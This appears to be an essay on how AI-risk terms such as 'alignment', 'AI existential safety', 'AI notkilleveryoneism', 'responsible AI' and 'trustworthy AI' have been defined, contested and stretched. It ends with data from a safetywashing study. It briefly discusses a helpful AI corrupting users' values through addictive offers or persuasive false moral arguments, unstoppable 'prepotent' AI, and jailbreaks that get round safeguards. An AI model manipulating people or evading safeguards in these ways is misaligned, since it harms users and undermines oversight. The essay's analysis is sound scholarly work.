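W. V. Quine had already suggested a reply in 1960. He said an explication doesn't have to mean the same as the original expression. Its author picks out the functions that make the expression worth bothering with, finds a clearer substitute that serves them, and treats everything else as "don't-cares". This works well if people agree on what the don't-cares are, but Christiano disagreed about that with Wei Dai, who defended the broad sense of "alignment".

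### What keeps a topic the same

Some revisions clearly change the subject. Someone who "improves" the word "cow" by making it mean foxes has just started talking about foxes. It is harder to say what a less drastic revision must preserve to keep the same subject. Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, observes that debates about whether conceptual engineering is possible are confusing because the participants start from very different accounts, which is also true here.

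Cappelen thinks that topics are coarser than meanings. Suppose two people say that Jill is smart, but compare her with slightly different groups, one of them her classmates. A third person can still report that both said Jill is smart, even though their standards differ a little. Cappelen argues that people can likewise keep talking about the same thing when a definition changes. His view suggests testing whether the same sentence can report what people said before and after the change. Koch and colleagues note that he allows this only within certain "limits of revision", but has no account of what topics are. This makes it hard to settle a disputed case using his view.

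Sawyer argues in *The role of concepts in fixing language* that the comparison with words like "smart" fails. People discussing tall five-year-olds and people discussing tall basketball players have different topics, because the heights they call tall don't overlap. But a topic can survive a redefinition that leaves no overlap. The definition of "atom" once required atoms to be indivisible and now requires them to be divisible. Nothing could satisfy both definitions, but scientists were talking about atoms all along.

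Sawyer distinguishes a word's meaning from the concept it expresses. The meaning depends on how a community uses the word, so it changes as opinions change. The concept depends on a relation to the property itself, so it can stay the same even if everyone is wrong about that property. In her chapter of the collection by Burgess and colleagues, she also proposes testing whether two people share a topic by giving each person's sense of the word its own label and seeing whether they still disagree. In Shakespeare's time, "meat" meant food in general, so someone from that period might insist to a modern speaker that an apple is meat. Separate labels for the old and new senses would end that argument, but not one between people who think whales are fish and people who think whales are mammals, because both are making claims about the same animals.

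This account is most convincing where there is an independent property that people can be right or wrong about. Sawyer extends it to marriage and other social matters by suggesting a link with moral truths, but leaves that link for later work. Her test can also mislead, since people who have separated the two senses may keep arguing simply because each side wants the more prestigious word.

Haslanger would look for the kind of thing that people have been tracking, whatever they believed about it. She adapts an account by Laura and François Schroeter. To decide what "water" refers to, they consider samples of it, how it behaves, what people use it for and what it symbolises, and ask which kind of thing best makes sense of all this. The answer is plausibly H2O. Aristotle thought water was an element, but he was talking about the same thing as modern chemists, because the word had a similar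 role in his community. Haslanger's approach also lets reformers say that people who denied a husband could rape his wife were wrong about rape, not just using the word differently.

However, the same history may support several interpretations. Haslanger herself doubts that there is always a single best one, and she isn't convinced that "marriage" always covered same-sex couples. For concepts like marriage, she puts more weight on their role in social life. The concept of a family, for example, helps people organise their domestic lives, and it can keep doing so as it comes to include more kinds of household.

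Other philosophers judge whether the topic is the same mainly by the concept's function. Prinzing's *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018) argues that reformers can dismiss the charge that they have changed the subject if they show that the old concept persists through the change. One way is to identify the concept's function and check that the new version still serves it. Thomasson suggests that one function of "marriage" is to mark out close relationships that society protects with a special status. Including same-sex couples serves that function better. She adds that we can also define "same topic" to suit our purposes, so there may be no single correct answer about whether the topic has changed.

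Cappelen denies that concepts have functions. He thinks the only safe thing to say about the function of "salmon" is that it lets people talk about salmon, which doesn't help us decide whether they are still talking about the same thing. Thomasson replies that forks have a function even though people use them in all sorts of ways. That seems right, but a function can be described more or less broadly. If the function of "alignment" is to direct effort towards preventing harm from AI, then "alignment" and "AI safety" have the same function and therefore the same subject. If we describe the function in enough detail, almost any revision of the term will change it.

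### Scoring the intent sense

Christiano's definition is fairly similar to earlier usage. Most alignment research already concerned the motives of AI systems, so researchers could usually adopt the narrow sense without reclassifying their work. The definition is less similar to the usage of people for whom "alignment" meant the question of whether AI would turn out well.

The definition is imprecise, as Christiano acknowledged. He considered the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and said that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem. The definition therefore relies on an idea that researchers still have to work out. Its advantage over "good outcomes" is that researchers can apply it by examining the system, rather than everything that might follow from running it.

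Researchers dispute whether the narrower meaning is fruitful. Rohin Shah liked separating a system's motivation from its competence because this isolated the most urgent difficulty. He argued that a system trying to do what people want may make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. Carnap hoped a good concept would make such general statements possible, though nobody can yet test this one on systems powerful enough to cause extinction. Shah also expected that a well-motivated system would easily realise it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai agreed that realising this would be easy but thought that helping would be much harder. He also asked how the system could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued.

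The definition is simple, but so is the broad one, and simplicity counts least.

Temperature was so exact and fruitful a concept that its differences from warmth hardly mattered. The intent sense of "alignment" is not yet as exact or fruitful. Christiano expected it to lead to a more precise concept, so it is perhaps closer to "warmer" than to "temperature", a useful intermediate step towards something researchers can measure.

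### Questions left without a name

People who used "alignment" in the broad sense could treat each of these as a question about alignment:

- Which values should AI systems aim at? Christiano's definition sets this aside.
- How can people protect their values from manipulation? Dai worried that even a system that was sincerely trying to help could corrupt its users' values. It might offer them something as addictive as social media but far more powerful, or give them so much power so quickly that their moral judgement couldn't keep up. If they asked it for moral arguments, it might produce ones that were wrong but extremely persuasive.
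- How can anyone verify that a system is aligned? A system can be trying to help even if nobody is able to confirm it.

The narrow sense affects the last question least, because a researcher can still ask how to verify that a system has the right intentions. But she would need another term for checking whether the system is safe to run.

### On which accounts the subject survives

On Cappelen's account, the narrower "alignment" is mostly still the same subject. If Dai and Christiano both say that alignment is unsolved, we can naturally report that they agree. We should be more careful if Christiano said that someone had solved alignment, because Dai would take the same words as a much larger claim. Testing whether we can report agreement therefore gives different results for different sentences, and Cappelen doesn't say how many failures would amount to a change of topic.

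One can also reasonably argue that the subject stays the same on Haslanger's account. If the research was mostly about motives, Christiano's definition described what researchers had been studying better than the broad definition did. But under her method, people's reasons for wanting the word also matter, and many wanted it because they cared about good outcomes. Both interpretations fit the history fairly well.

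For Prinzing and Thomasson, the answer depends on what "alignment" was for. If its function was to pick out a technical problem for research, the narrow sense does that better and the subject stays the same. If its function was to keep attention on everything a good outcome requires, the narrow sense defeats that purpose. The choice of values was one of Quine's "don't-cares" for Christiano's purposes, since it could be left to other research, but for Dai's it was one of the main reasons to have the word.

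Sawyer's test gives the clearest indication that the narrower "alignment" is a different subject. Once the two men could call the narrow problem "intent alignment", they had little left to disagree about over what alignment is. They still disagreed about which problems mattered most, but people can disagree about priorities while discussing two different subjects. This makes "alignment" look more like "meat" than "whale".

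Christiano and Dai did share a subject when they discussed human values. Christiano had said that people's values change over time and that people have preferences about how they change. Dai objected that mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, not just to develop in ways they like, and that the same might hold for values. New labels wouldn't settle that disagreement, so it passes Sawyer's test.

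### Would it matter if the subject changed?

One reply to Strawson is that changing the subject does no harm if the omitted questions get their own names. Topic continuity may not be worth much in itself. *Do you value topic continuity* (Huetter Almerigi 2024) asks why we should aim for it, and contrasts Cappelen's insistence on it with the philosopher Richard Rorty's preference for discontinuity. Belleri (2021) argues that the objection loses much of its force once we accept that some inquiries are "semantically progressive", meaning that they permit changes of meaning. Research on new AI systems could well be such an inquiry, since people expect its early vocabulary to change.

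Some of the topics that a narrower "alignment" leaves out already have names. Krueger's "assurance" covers verification, and choosing values is called both "value alignment" and "goalcraft". Protecting people's values from manipulation has no settled name, although Christiano has called the danger "value corruption". The narrow sense of "alignment" probably does little harm for specialists who know these terms.

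Dai worried that the narrow sense would make the excluded problems seem less important. Christiano partly accepted this. He said it was bad to use a definition to rank research implicitly, and that he should not have defended his by calling the excluded problems much less urgent. He also said it wasn't obvious that alignment in his sense should take priority over them. These concessions answer the objection to his reasons, but readers who see only the definition won't know he made them.

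New names are also of limited use to people who don't know the subject has been divided. Cappelen points out that strangers in different places and years rely on a shared word to follow a conversation. Someone who has read about "alignment" for years to learn whether AI will turn out well has no reason to look up "goalcraft". She could easily do what Dai warned of and mistake progress on the intentions of AI systems for an answer to her original question.

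## "AI notkilleveryoneism" and other new words

People who are tired of arguing over "AI safety" and "alignment" can leave both terms to their rivals and coin their own. But Chalmers's point that new words are hard to establish applies here, because anyone who was content with the old term has little reason to switch.

New terms for the effort to stop AI from wiping out humanity include "AI existential safety," which sounds like a research field, and "AI notkilleveryoneism," which sounds like a joke.

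### A name nobody else would want

The Wiktionary entry copied in legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism* credits the word to Yudkowsky and dates it to 2023. The entry quotes no text from that year, so he may have used the word earlier. It was in use by 21 March 2023, when a post on MIRI's website discussed a neglected class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The old word in brackets suggests the writer didn't expect every reader to know the new one.

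The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor, who thinks the movement's political strategy is hopeless, gave an account of the coinage in 2025. He says that people worried about extinction gave up "AI safety" and then "AI alignment" because groups with smaller concerns kept taking over the name to borrow its authority. Yudkowsky then tried to find one that nobody could take over. His account is a little too neat, since MIRI had adopted "alignment" before the meaning of "AI safety" had widened much. But the motive fits Yudkowsky's later complaint that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair need separate names.

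Landau-Taylor says the word unsurprisingly failed to catch on even among the people it describes, but there is some evidence against him. Worley (2023) titled a May blog post *AI Notkilleveryoneism*. Another blogger complained of "Bad AI NotKillEveryoneism takes", meaning feeble arguments for dismissing the danger. A LessWrong writer addressed his advice about terminology to "AI-not-kill-everyone-ists". A participant in an Alignment Forum discussion said he would rename the forum after "AIdontkilleveryoneism" if anyone could find a version that was easy to say.

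The word spread somewhat, since people other than Yudkowsky used it in his sense and their readers understood them. But all of these people were already close to the movement, and the spelling keeps changing. They seem to have been sharing a joke more than adopting a term. Landau-Taylor is probably right about the movement as a whole.

### "AI existential safety"

Three years earlier, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) had kept the word "safety" but added "existential" to it. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, explained why in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said that once "AI safety" became respectable around 2015 and 2016, people worried about extinction began using it as a euphemism. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake,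 because computer scientists were then reluctant to discuss any bad results of their work. But by 2020 he had repeatedly heard people say that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety", even though an outsider could reasonably expect the term to include preventing car crashes.

With the adjective "existential", Critch and Krueger could leave plain "safety" to people who work on cars and then explain how the two subjects relate. A technique that makes present systems safe may also work on far more powerful ones. If it doesn't, it may give people a false sense of security. Problems that usually count as ethics, such as fairness and accountability, could also affect human survival once AI has enough influence on the world.

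Critch's term wasn't meant to keep other researchers out. He told his interviewer that people worried about extinction and people worried about unfair loans both need computer scientists to admit that their work can do harm, and that those who get "irate" at the second group for its priorities are slowing that change. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection to a separate discipline for extinction risk therefore has less force against Critch's term than against Yudkowsky's.

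The new term also separated existential safety from alignment. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten kinds of research out of ten for how much they helped existential safety. He called the scores entirely subjective. Making systems robust to unfamiliar conditions and teaching them people's preferences each got 1, fairness got 6, and accountability got 8. He thought companies would pay for robust and obedient systems anyway. He worried more about many systems interacting, each doing what its owner wanted, and producing results that nobody wanted. Air pollution happens in much the same way, because each driver gains more from a journey than she loses from her own exhaust.

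Christiano disagreed in the comments, arguing that if developers could control what their systems were trying to do, they would be less likely to release systems that competently did things no one wanted. The two men disagreed about what would prevent a catastrophe, and they could state that disagreement only because they had separate words for the method and the goal instead of calling both "alignment."

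### A definition that moved anyway

"Existential safety" is more specific than "AI safety", but people have still defined it in different ways.

| Date | Source | What "existential" covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Critch's interview | Human extinction only |
| November 2020 | Critch's post | Risks comparable to extinction, or greater, in moral significance |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, for example through extinction |

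In the interview, Critch said that computer scientists are allergic to vague terms, and that it is easier to agree on whether humans still exist than on what would be equally bad. He preferred to call other very large dangers "societal scale risk", so that people who wanted to prevent a permanent dictatorship wouldn't have to argue about whether it was worse than extinction. Two months later, Critch gave the broader definition in his post. He expected it to have "reasonable staying power" because it made clear how the term related to existence, though his earlier definition surely did that better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is closer to Nick Bostrom's original idea of existential risk, which would include a permanent dictatorship.

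These differences are small compared with the ones over "AI safety", and people who use one definition would easily recognise the subject under another. Still, one of the people who introduced the term, not a hostile outsider, widened its meaning within six months.

### How far the two terms spread

Institutions have taken up "AI existential safety". The Future of Life Institute's definition covers research into how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and what kinds of work could reduce the risk. It also includes arguments that existing lists of technical problems are misguided. An academic book chapter, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls itself a history of AI existential safety and says that formal work began in the 2000s, when people would probably have said "Friendly AI" instead.

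However, the term hasn't become the movement's everyday name. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion always stressed that he worked on "AI existential safety", but another said that listeners tend to hear this as "AI safety" and think of self-driving cars. Elsewhere, a commenter wished for a standard name for all work to reduce existential risk from AI, including policy and lobbying, so that "alignment" could mean something narrower. "Existential safety" would fit, but he either didn't think of it or didn't consider it standard.

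Critch and Krueger's report also introduced "prepotent" as a term for an AI system that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people would be unable to stop. They wanted an alternative to "superintelligence" because a system could be unstoppable without being better than people at everything, just as a virus can kill its host without being intelligent. "Prepotent" is a real English word meaning very powerful, but few people know it, and Critch and Krueger noted that related words in several other languages mean arrogant or despotic. The term seems to be used mostly in discussions of their report. Readers can work out roughly what "existential safety" means without having seen the report, which probably helped that term spread more widely.

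Nobody appears to have published a year-by-year count of either "AI notkilleveryoneism" or "AI existential safety", and a fair comparison would be difficult. An exact search for "AI notkilleveryoneism" would miss most of the spellings above, and one for "AI existential safety" would miss papers that use only "existential safety", as Critch and Krueger often do. The result would also depend largely on which texts were counted, since academic papers would use the formal term more and forum posts the comic one. Web searches would also count copies, such as reprinted dictionary entries.

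### Can a silly name be taken seriously?

The term "AI notkilleveryoneism" is partly meant to put off people who want money and respectability. But people working to prevent extinction need both too, and they are likely to have trouble getting a government grant for work described that way.

A silly name can still succeed. One person on the Effective Altruism Forum listed several successful names that had started as jokes or sounded like them. He noted that "Brexit" was a play on "Grexit", the word for a possible Greek exit from the euro. "YIMBY" ("yes in my back yard") plays on another silly name, "NIMBY", and the people who use it have built a coalition and got housing policies passed. He also mentioned #MeToo, "junk bonds", the "unicorn" companies that investors admire, "RINO" for a Republican in name only, and "Don't Say Gay", the critics' name for a Florida bill.

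The list shows that a comic origin needn't stop a word from spreading, but several of the examples differ from Yudkowsky's term. "RINO" and "Don't Say Gay" name something the speaker opposes, so ridicule is an advantage. Both sides of the argument used "Brexit". "YIMBY" is the closest parallel, because a group chose it for itself and then had to persuade officials. But it has only two syllables, and it benefited from people already knowing "NIMBY".

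Even some sympathisers doubt that silliness does more good than harm. The LessWrong writer who addressed his readers as "AI-not-kill-everyone-ists" liked "FOOM", Yudkowsky's word for a very sudden growth in an AI's abilities, but advised them to stop using it. He said that people find the word funny and don't engage with the serious ideas behind it. He thought that a movement asking the world to stop building advanced AI already sounded strange enough. His advice seems to apply equally to "AI-not-kill-everyone-ists", though he didn't apply it there.

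### What if AI doesn't kill everyone?

Another objection is that the name is inaccurate. One LessWrong commenter thought that AI systems that seized power would probably not kill all humans, because they might care about people a little or have reasons to bargain with others who did. He still thought there was a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die. He compared the name to "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". Someone might reasonably want to keep Vladimir Putin from gaining power because of the wars that could follow, but that name would suggest the much stranger fear that he would kill everyone in the United States. He also noted that Yudkowsky himself sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

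Supporters could fairly answer that a name can refer to the worst outcome without predicting it, but listeners may still take the name literally. Someone who decides that AI is unlikely to kill every last person may then reject the speaker's whole case, even though the speaker would be nearly as alarmed by an AI that killed half of humanity and ruled the rest. Critch's original restriction to extinction has the same weakness, while his later definition and the Future of Life Institute's avoid it.

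Some people find "notkilleveryoneism" too weak. Worley was pleased that people could talk more openly about the danger after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but said it still felt weird to say that the stakes were higher than "merely killing all humans". The word is so literal that it can't easily cover his concern or the commenter's, though this also makes it hard for outsiders to apply it to biased hiring software.

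### Koch's case for keeping the old word

In *How words matter*, Koch (2023) gives a psychological reason to revise an existing word instead of replacing it. He relies on two tendencies that psychologists have found in people learning or interpreting words.

People tend to assume that an unfamiliar word refers to something they don't already have a name for, a tendency psychologists call mutual exclusivity. In a 1981 study, Jerome Kagan let small children play with a doll, a dog and an unfamiliar object, and then asked them for "the zoob". Children as young as 22 months tended to choose the unfamiliar object. Adults make the same assumption. In 1992 Roberta Golinkoff and colleagues showed university students three objects they had names for and one they didn't, such as the tip of a broom handle, and used an invented word like "dax". Every student took the word to mean the object they couldn't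 name.

People also tend to think that a noun names a real kind of thing, whose members have a lot in common and rarely stop being members. Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman found in 1999 that children aged five and seven thought a characteristic was more lasting when it was described with a noun, such as "carrot-eater". Katherine Ritchie later found similar results in adults, using completely invented nouns.

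Koch's main example is a proposal by Andy Clark and David Chalmers to extend the word "belief" to information that someone keeps in a notebook or phone and can easily look up. They think the wider category is more natural and explains more. Widening "belief" avoids two mistakes that a new word for the wider category, such as "alliefs", would encourage. Because of mutual exclusivity, people would tend to think that alliefs were different from beliefs, even though every belief would be an allief. They would also go on treating beliefs in the old, narrow sense as a genuine kind. Getting rid of the word "belief" wouldn't solve the problem at once, because people would remember it and still assume a contrast.

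The argument applies when the old category has a name and the new one doesn't, when the two overlap considerably, and when the new category is more unified and informative than the old one. It also applies to narrowing a word's meaning, as astronomers did with "planet". Koch presents it as one consideration that others may outweigh. He expects the argument to matter less in a small expert community, whose members can learn how the two words are related, though he says no controlled studies have confirmed this.

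"AI existential safety" mostly avoids sounding like a separate field from AI safety. Research that Koch cites shows that people will accept two names for a thing if they can see that one category includes the other, and the word "safety" helps them see that here. "AI notkilleveryoneism" has no such clue, so a newcomer who hears it alongside "AI safety" would probably conclude that people who work on AI safety are doing something other than trying to stop AI from killing everyone.

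Whether this would be a mistake depends on how much the two fields overlap. Koch grants that if they overlap too little, mutual exclusivity becomes a reason to choose a new word, because people should keep the categories apart. Yudkowsky thinks "AI safety" has come to refer mostly to other problems, so the contrast would suit him. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think extinction risk belongs with the rest of AI safety, so they would find the contrast misleading even if they and Yudkowsky agreed on all the psychology.

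### "Doomer"

When a movement rejects its old name without agreeing on a new one, other people have to choose what to call it. This movement's opponents came up with "doomer". Landau-Taylor used the word throughout his essay and apologised for being rude, saying he knew of no other clear, short name.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion had made the same complaint at more length. People told him that "AI safety" now referred to a different group and that he was being rude when he said "doomers". He offered to switch as soon as they agreed on another name, but thought that finding one was their responsibility. Others in the discussion were surprised that "AI safety" was no longer acceptable. When someone explained that Yudkowsky now associated the phrase with fashionable academic topics, another replied that people usually call those topics "AI ethics". So at least some readers of a forum devoted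 partly to AI risk still used "AI safety" in the sense that Yudkowsky had given up on.

"Doomer" is a poor description of many people it refers to. It suggests someone who expects the worst, while "AI safety" and "notkilleveryoneism" both describe an aim. Someone can want to reduce the risk of extinction without expecting extinction to happen. Critch said in his Future of Life Institute interview that he had written for readers who put the chance of an existential catastrophe as low as 1 percent, as well as those who put it at 30.

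The research on nouns suggests another drawback. If a noun makes a trait seem permanent, calling someone a "doomer" may make her worry sound like part of her personality, when it could be a conclusion she reached from evidence and might abandon. The experiments Koch describes didn't test "doomer," but it is a noun for a person, like "carrot-eater."

Some members of the movement have started calling themselves doomers anyway. One wrote that "we doomers" are unhappy about the possibility of AI killing all humans because "we are human". If enough of them do this, the word may stop being an insult, though it would still suggest that they expect to lose. Some of the slurs on which Matsui based an account of how new senses spread have stopped being insults in this way.

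### If a new word succeeds

Other groups haven't adopted the term "AI notkilleveryoneism" for their own purposes, but they have had little reason to try. No institute has the word in its name, and no one has set aside a budget for it. Its record so far therefore doesn't show that it would keep its meaning if it became popular.

The critic in the LessWrong discussion thought outsiders would take over a more respectable replacement, as they had "AI safety". He found one suggestion, "AI pessimist", tolerable but predicted the same would happen to it if it caught on. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one participant argued that a word can become mainstream and still reliably refer to catastrophe only if the idea of catastrophe becomes mainstream too. Until then, he said, people should expect either a diluted word or an obscure one. He thought "catastrophic risk" could easily come to cover accidents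 that kill dozens of people, and that "existential risk" was less likely to be diluted but still could be.

His argument is persuasive about names that confer status or money, since other people will want them, but wanting a name isn't enough to make it fit. Critch expected technical terms to keep their meanings when those meanings match ordinary usage. He predicted that "AI safety" would continue to cover self-driving cars because "safety" covers them in everyday English, and that a special sense confined to extinction would not last outside the group that invented it. By this standard, "notkilleveryoneism" should keep its meaning very well, however few people use it. "Existential safety" should keep its meaning fairly well, although people already speak of an "existential threat" to a company or a political party and could stretch "existential safety" in the same way.

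A descriptive term like Critch's thus seems the better choice for anyone who needs to work with universities and governments. It is somewhat easier to stretch than "AI notkilleveryoneism" but much more likely to be accepted, and when someone does stretch it, people can correct them by pointing to the adjective. They can't do that with "AI safety", because the everyday meaning of "safety" supports the broader use.

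## "Responsible AI" and definitions that carry approval

The term "responsible AI" expresses approval of what it describes, as do "trustworthy", "safe" and, to a lesser extent, "aligned", whereas Critch's "existential safety" mostly names a subject of research. So whoever decides what counts as responsible also decides what receives that approval.

### Stevenson's persuasive definitions

In 1938 the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson described how people can use definitions to redirect approval. He held that many words have a descriptive meaning, which settles what they apply to, and an emotive meaning, which expresses an attitude. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning and keeps the emotive one, so people come to approve of something new. According to a passage quoted in ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, people do this "consciously or unconsciously", so someone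 who offers such a definition may be sincere.

Stevenson's example is a conversation about a friend. One speaker points to the friend's poor education and lack of literary references, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other says he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a far deeper culture than many people. The two may agree on every fact about the friend. The second speaker wants people to give imagination the admiration they have been giving to education.

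Stevenson also described the reverse, in which a word keeps its descriptive meaning but the attitude it expresses changes, as when someone uses "blackguard" as praise. American officials who came to treat "AI safety" as a suspect phrase did something similar.

A standard criticism is that a definition can redirect approval without being a trick. If imagination deserves more admiration than a good education, the second speaker has improved on the old idea of culture. Anyone who defines "justice" or "disability" will affect what people approve of, whether or not they mean to. One later proposal is to treat a persuasive definition as a kind of argument, which can be good or bad. On that view, someone who redefines "responsible" must give people a reason why the new meaning deserves the approval the word already carries.

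### Three definitions of "responsible"

Companies took up "responsible AI" in the late 2010s. Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 and published a Responsible AI Standard in 2022. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and then built a "responsible AI" programme on them. Britain's national research agency put £31 million into a programme called Responsible AI UK in 2023. British researchers already knew the idea of "responsible innovation" from a framework that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published in 2013.

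Microsoft's technical documentation has defined responsible AI as building and using AI in a safe, trustworthy and ethical way. This defines "responsible", a word of approval, using three more words of approval. The company's six principles are more informative, and they differ a good deal from what the other two bodies ask for.

| Body | What it asks for | What it could approve | What it would reject |
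|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability | A well-tested system sold to an army | A face recognition service that often fails for some ethnic groups |
| US Department of Defense (2020) | Staff who remain answerable, and systems that are equitable, traceable, reliable and possible to switch off | Targeting software under a commander's control | A weapon that nobody can shut down |
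| Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council | Researchers who anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on them, consult other people and act on what they learn | Almost any project whose team has done this | A project whose team ignored foreseeable effects |

Microsoft's principles mainly cover the product, the Defense Department's also cover the chain of command, and the research council's cover how scientists work. The same targeting software could satisfy all three sets of principles, which may surprise someone who takes "responsible" to mean that a developer refrains from dangerous uses.

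The phrase "responsible AI" has kept spreading. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) uses it as an umbrella term for people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction, partly because "ethics" and "safety" have both become names of camps. *Responsible AI in Marketing* (Ozturkcan and Bozdağ, 2025) connects it with consumer trust and with "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do. Governments have held a series of summits on responsible AI in the military, most recently in Spain in February 2026.

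The clearest persuasive definition came from the Pentagon in January 2026. In an AI strategy memo, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, offered to clarify what "responsible AI" meant there. He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and called for models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. In 2020 the department had used "responsible" mostly for limits it placed on itself, but the memo used it partly for removing limits. Hegseth argued that suppliers' restrictions get in the way of soldiers, but a reader who knew only the older principles could easily misunderstand what the department was now promising.

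### How Europe arrived at "trustworthy AI"

The European Commission preferred the phrase "trustworthy AI". An expert group of 52 people published ethics guidelines under that name in April 2019. MercatorNet's *Trustworthy AI?* summarises them as requiring a system to be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, gave an unusually frank account of how it worked.

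Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition and AI that conceals what it is. Industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines, which refer instead to "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh.

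The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of people. The strongest objections to that section came from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if it stayed, so industry pressure doesn't explain every omission.

In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members of the European Commission's expert group on AI from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Only four of the members were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta add the lobbying associations to the companies and get 26, half the group. Metzinger accused companies and politicians of "ethics-washing", which he defined as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

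In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also called the phrase "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that an untrustworthy government with good, robust AI would be better at behaving badly. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) quotes his description of the phrase as "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers".

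Metzinger was well placed to see how the red lines disappeared. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019), another of his collaborators, expressed the same disappointment, though he had also helped to write passages that the group rejected. The claim that industry invented the phrase is less secure, because Freiman could not trace its origin and found that it became popular with the group's own first draft, in December 2018.

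Metzinger did not oppose using ethics to sell technology. He called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. In a 2021 interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, he said the basic European idea was exactly right and that trustworthy technology might give Europe an advantage over America and China. He seems to have objected mainly to claiming that advantage without any firm prohibitions to support the claim.

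Freiman explains the philosophical complaint through the difference between trust and reliance. People rely on a bridge, but they trust a friend, who can betray them. If people speak of trusting an AI system, they may start to hold the machine responsible instead of the company that made it. Mark Ryan, another philosopher, has proposed replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", which would describe much of what engineers can test, without the moral praise. Freiman expects "trustworthy AI" to stay in use anyway, since policymakers, investors and researchers already use it.

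### Engineering the concept of responsibility

A product can meet every definition in the table and still leave nobody to blame when it hurts someone. Suppose a carefully tested self-driving car causes an accident that its makers couldn't have foreseen and its owner couldn't have prevented. The car isn't a moral agent, and no human controlled what happened, so nobody seems to be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

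In 2022 the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler proposed treating the gap as a problem for conceptual engineering. Whether it exists depends on what responsibility requires, and they think that is partly for users of the concept to choose. They list six things people use the concept for:

- judging a person's conduct
- settling who must explain an outcome
- teaching moral norms
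- deciding what someone deserves
- giving people incentives
- settling who pays compensation

They then compare two versions of the concept. In the first, people are responsible only for what they control in a demanding sense, which leaves a gap. In the second, taken from Sven Nyholm, people are responsible if they supervise the system and work with it, roughly as a parent supervises a small child. They argue that the second version serves most of the six purposes at least as well. Parents often have to answer for actions of their children that they didn't control, and an operator who expects to be held responsible has a reason to train the system better.

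Desert is the hardest case, because it seems unfair to punish someone for an accident she couldn't prevent. Himmelreich and Köhler reply with the example of an adult who starts a bank robbery with a child and then stays in the background. If the child badly hurts a bystander, the adult deserves blame despite lacking strong control over the child. But that adult set out to commit a crime, while the car's owner only went for a drive. Himmelreich and Köhler also suggest that people may need to revise the concept of desert, which makes their proposal considerably more ambitious.

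Their proposal has the structure of a persuasive definition, since "responsible" still implies blame while the conditions for deserving blame change. They are open about this and argue for each step, so the proposal shows why the structure alone is no objection. It still matters whom the change would benefit. They want to close responsibility gaps partly because the gaps may slow the adoption of useful AI. Some people want to ban autonomous weapons because nobody would be responsible for what the weapons do. That argument fails if supervising a weapon is enough to make an officer responsible, even though the officer has no more control over the weapon than before.

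### Safetywashing

A company that calls its model safe can reassure customers and regulators, and a researcher whose project counts as safety work can apply for safety grants. Safetywashing takes advantage of these benefits. In the forum post *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) explained the word by comparing it to greenwashing, such as an oil company advertising its two-acre butterfly preserve. A second post, *Beware safety-washing*, was drafted before its writer noticed Scholl's, so the idea had evidently occurred to more than one person.

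In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the accusation measurable by testing whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. Each model's position on that dimension was its capabilities score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they have no consistent relation, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

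| Safety test | What a good score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer, a common measure of "alignment" | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
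| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

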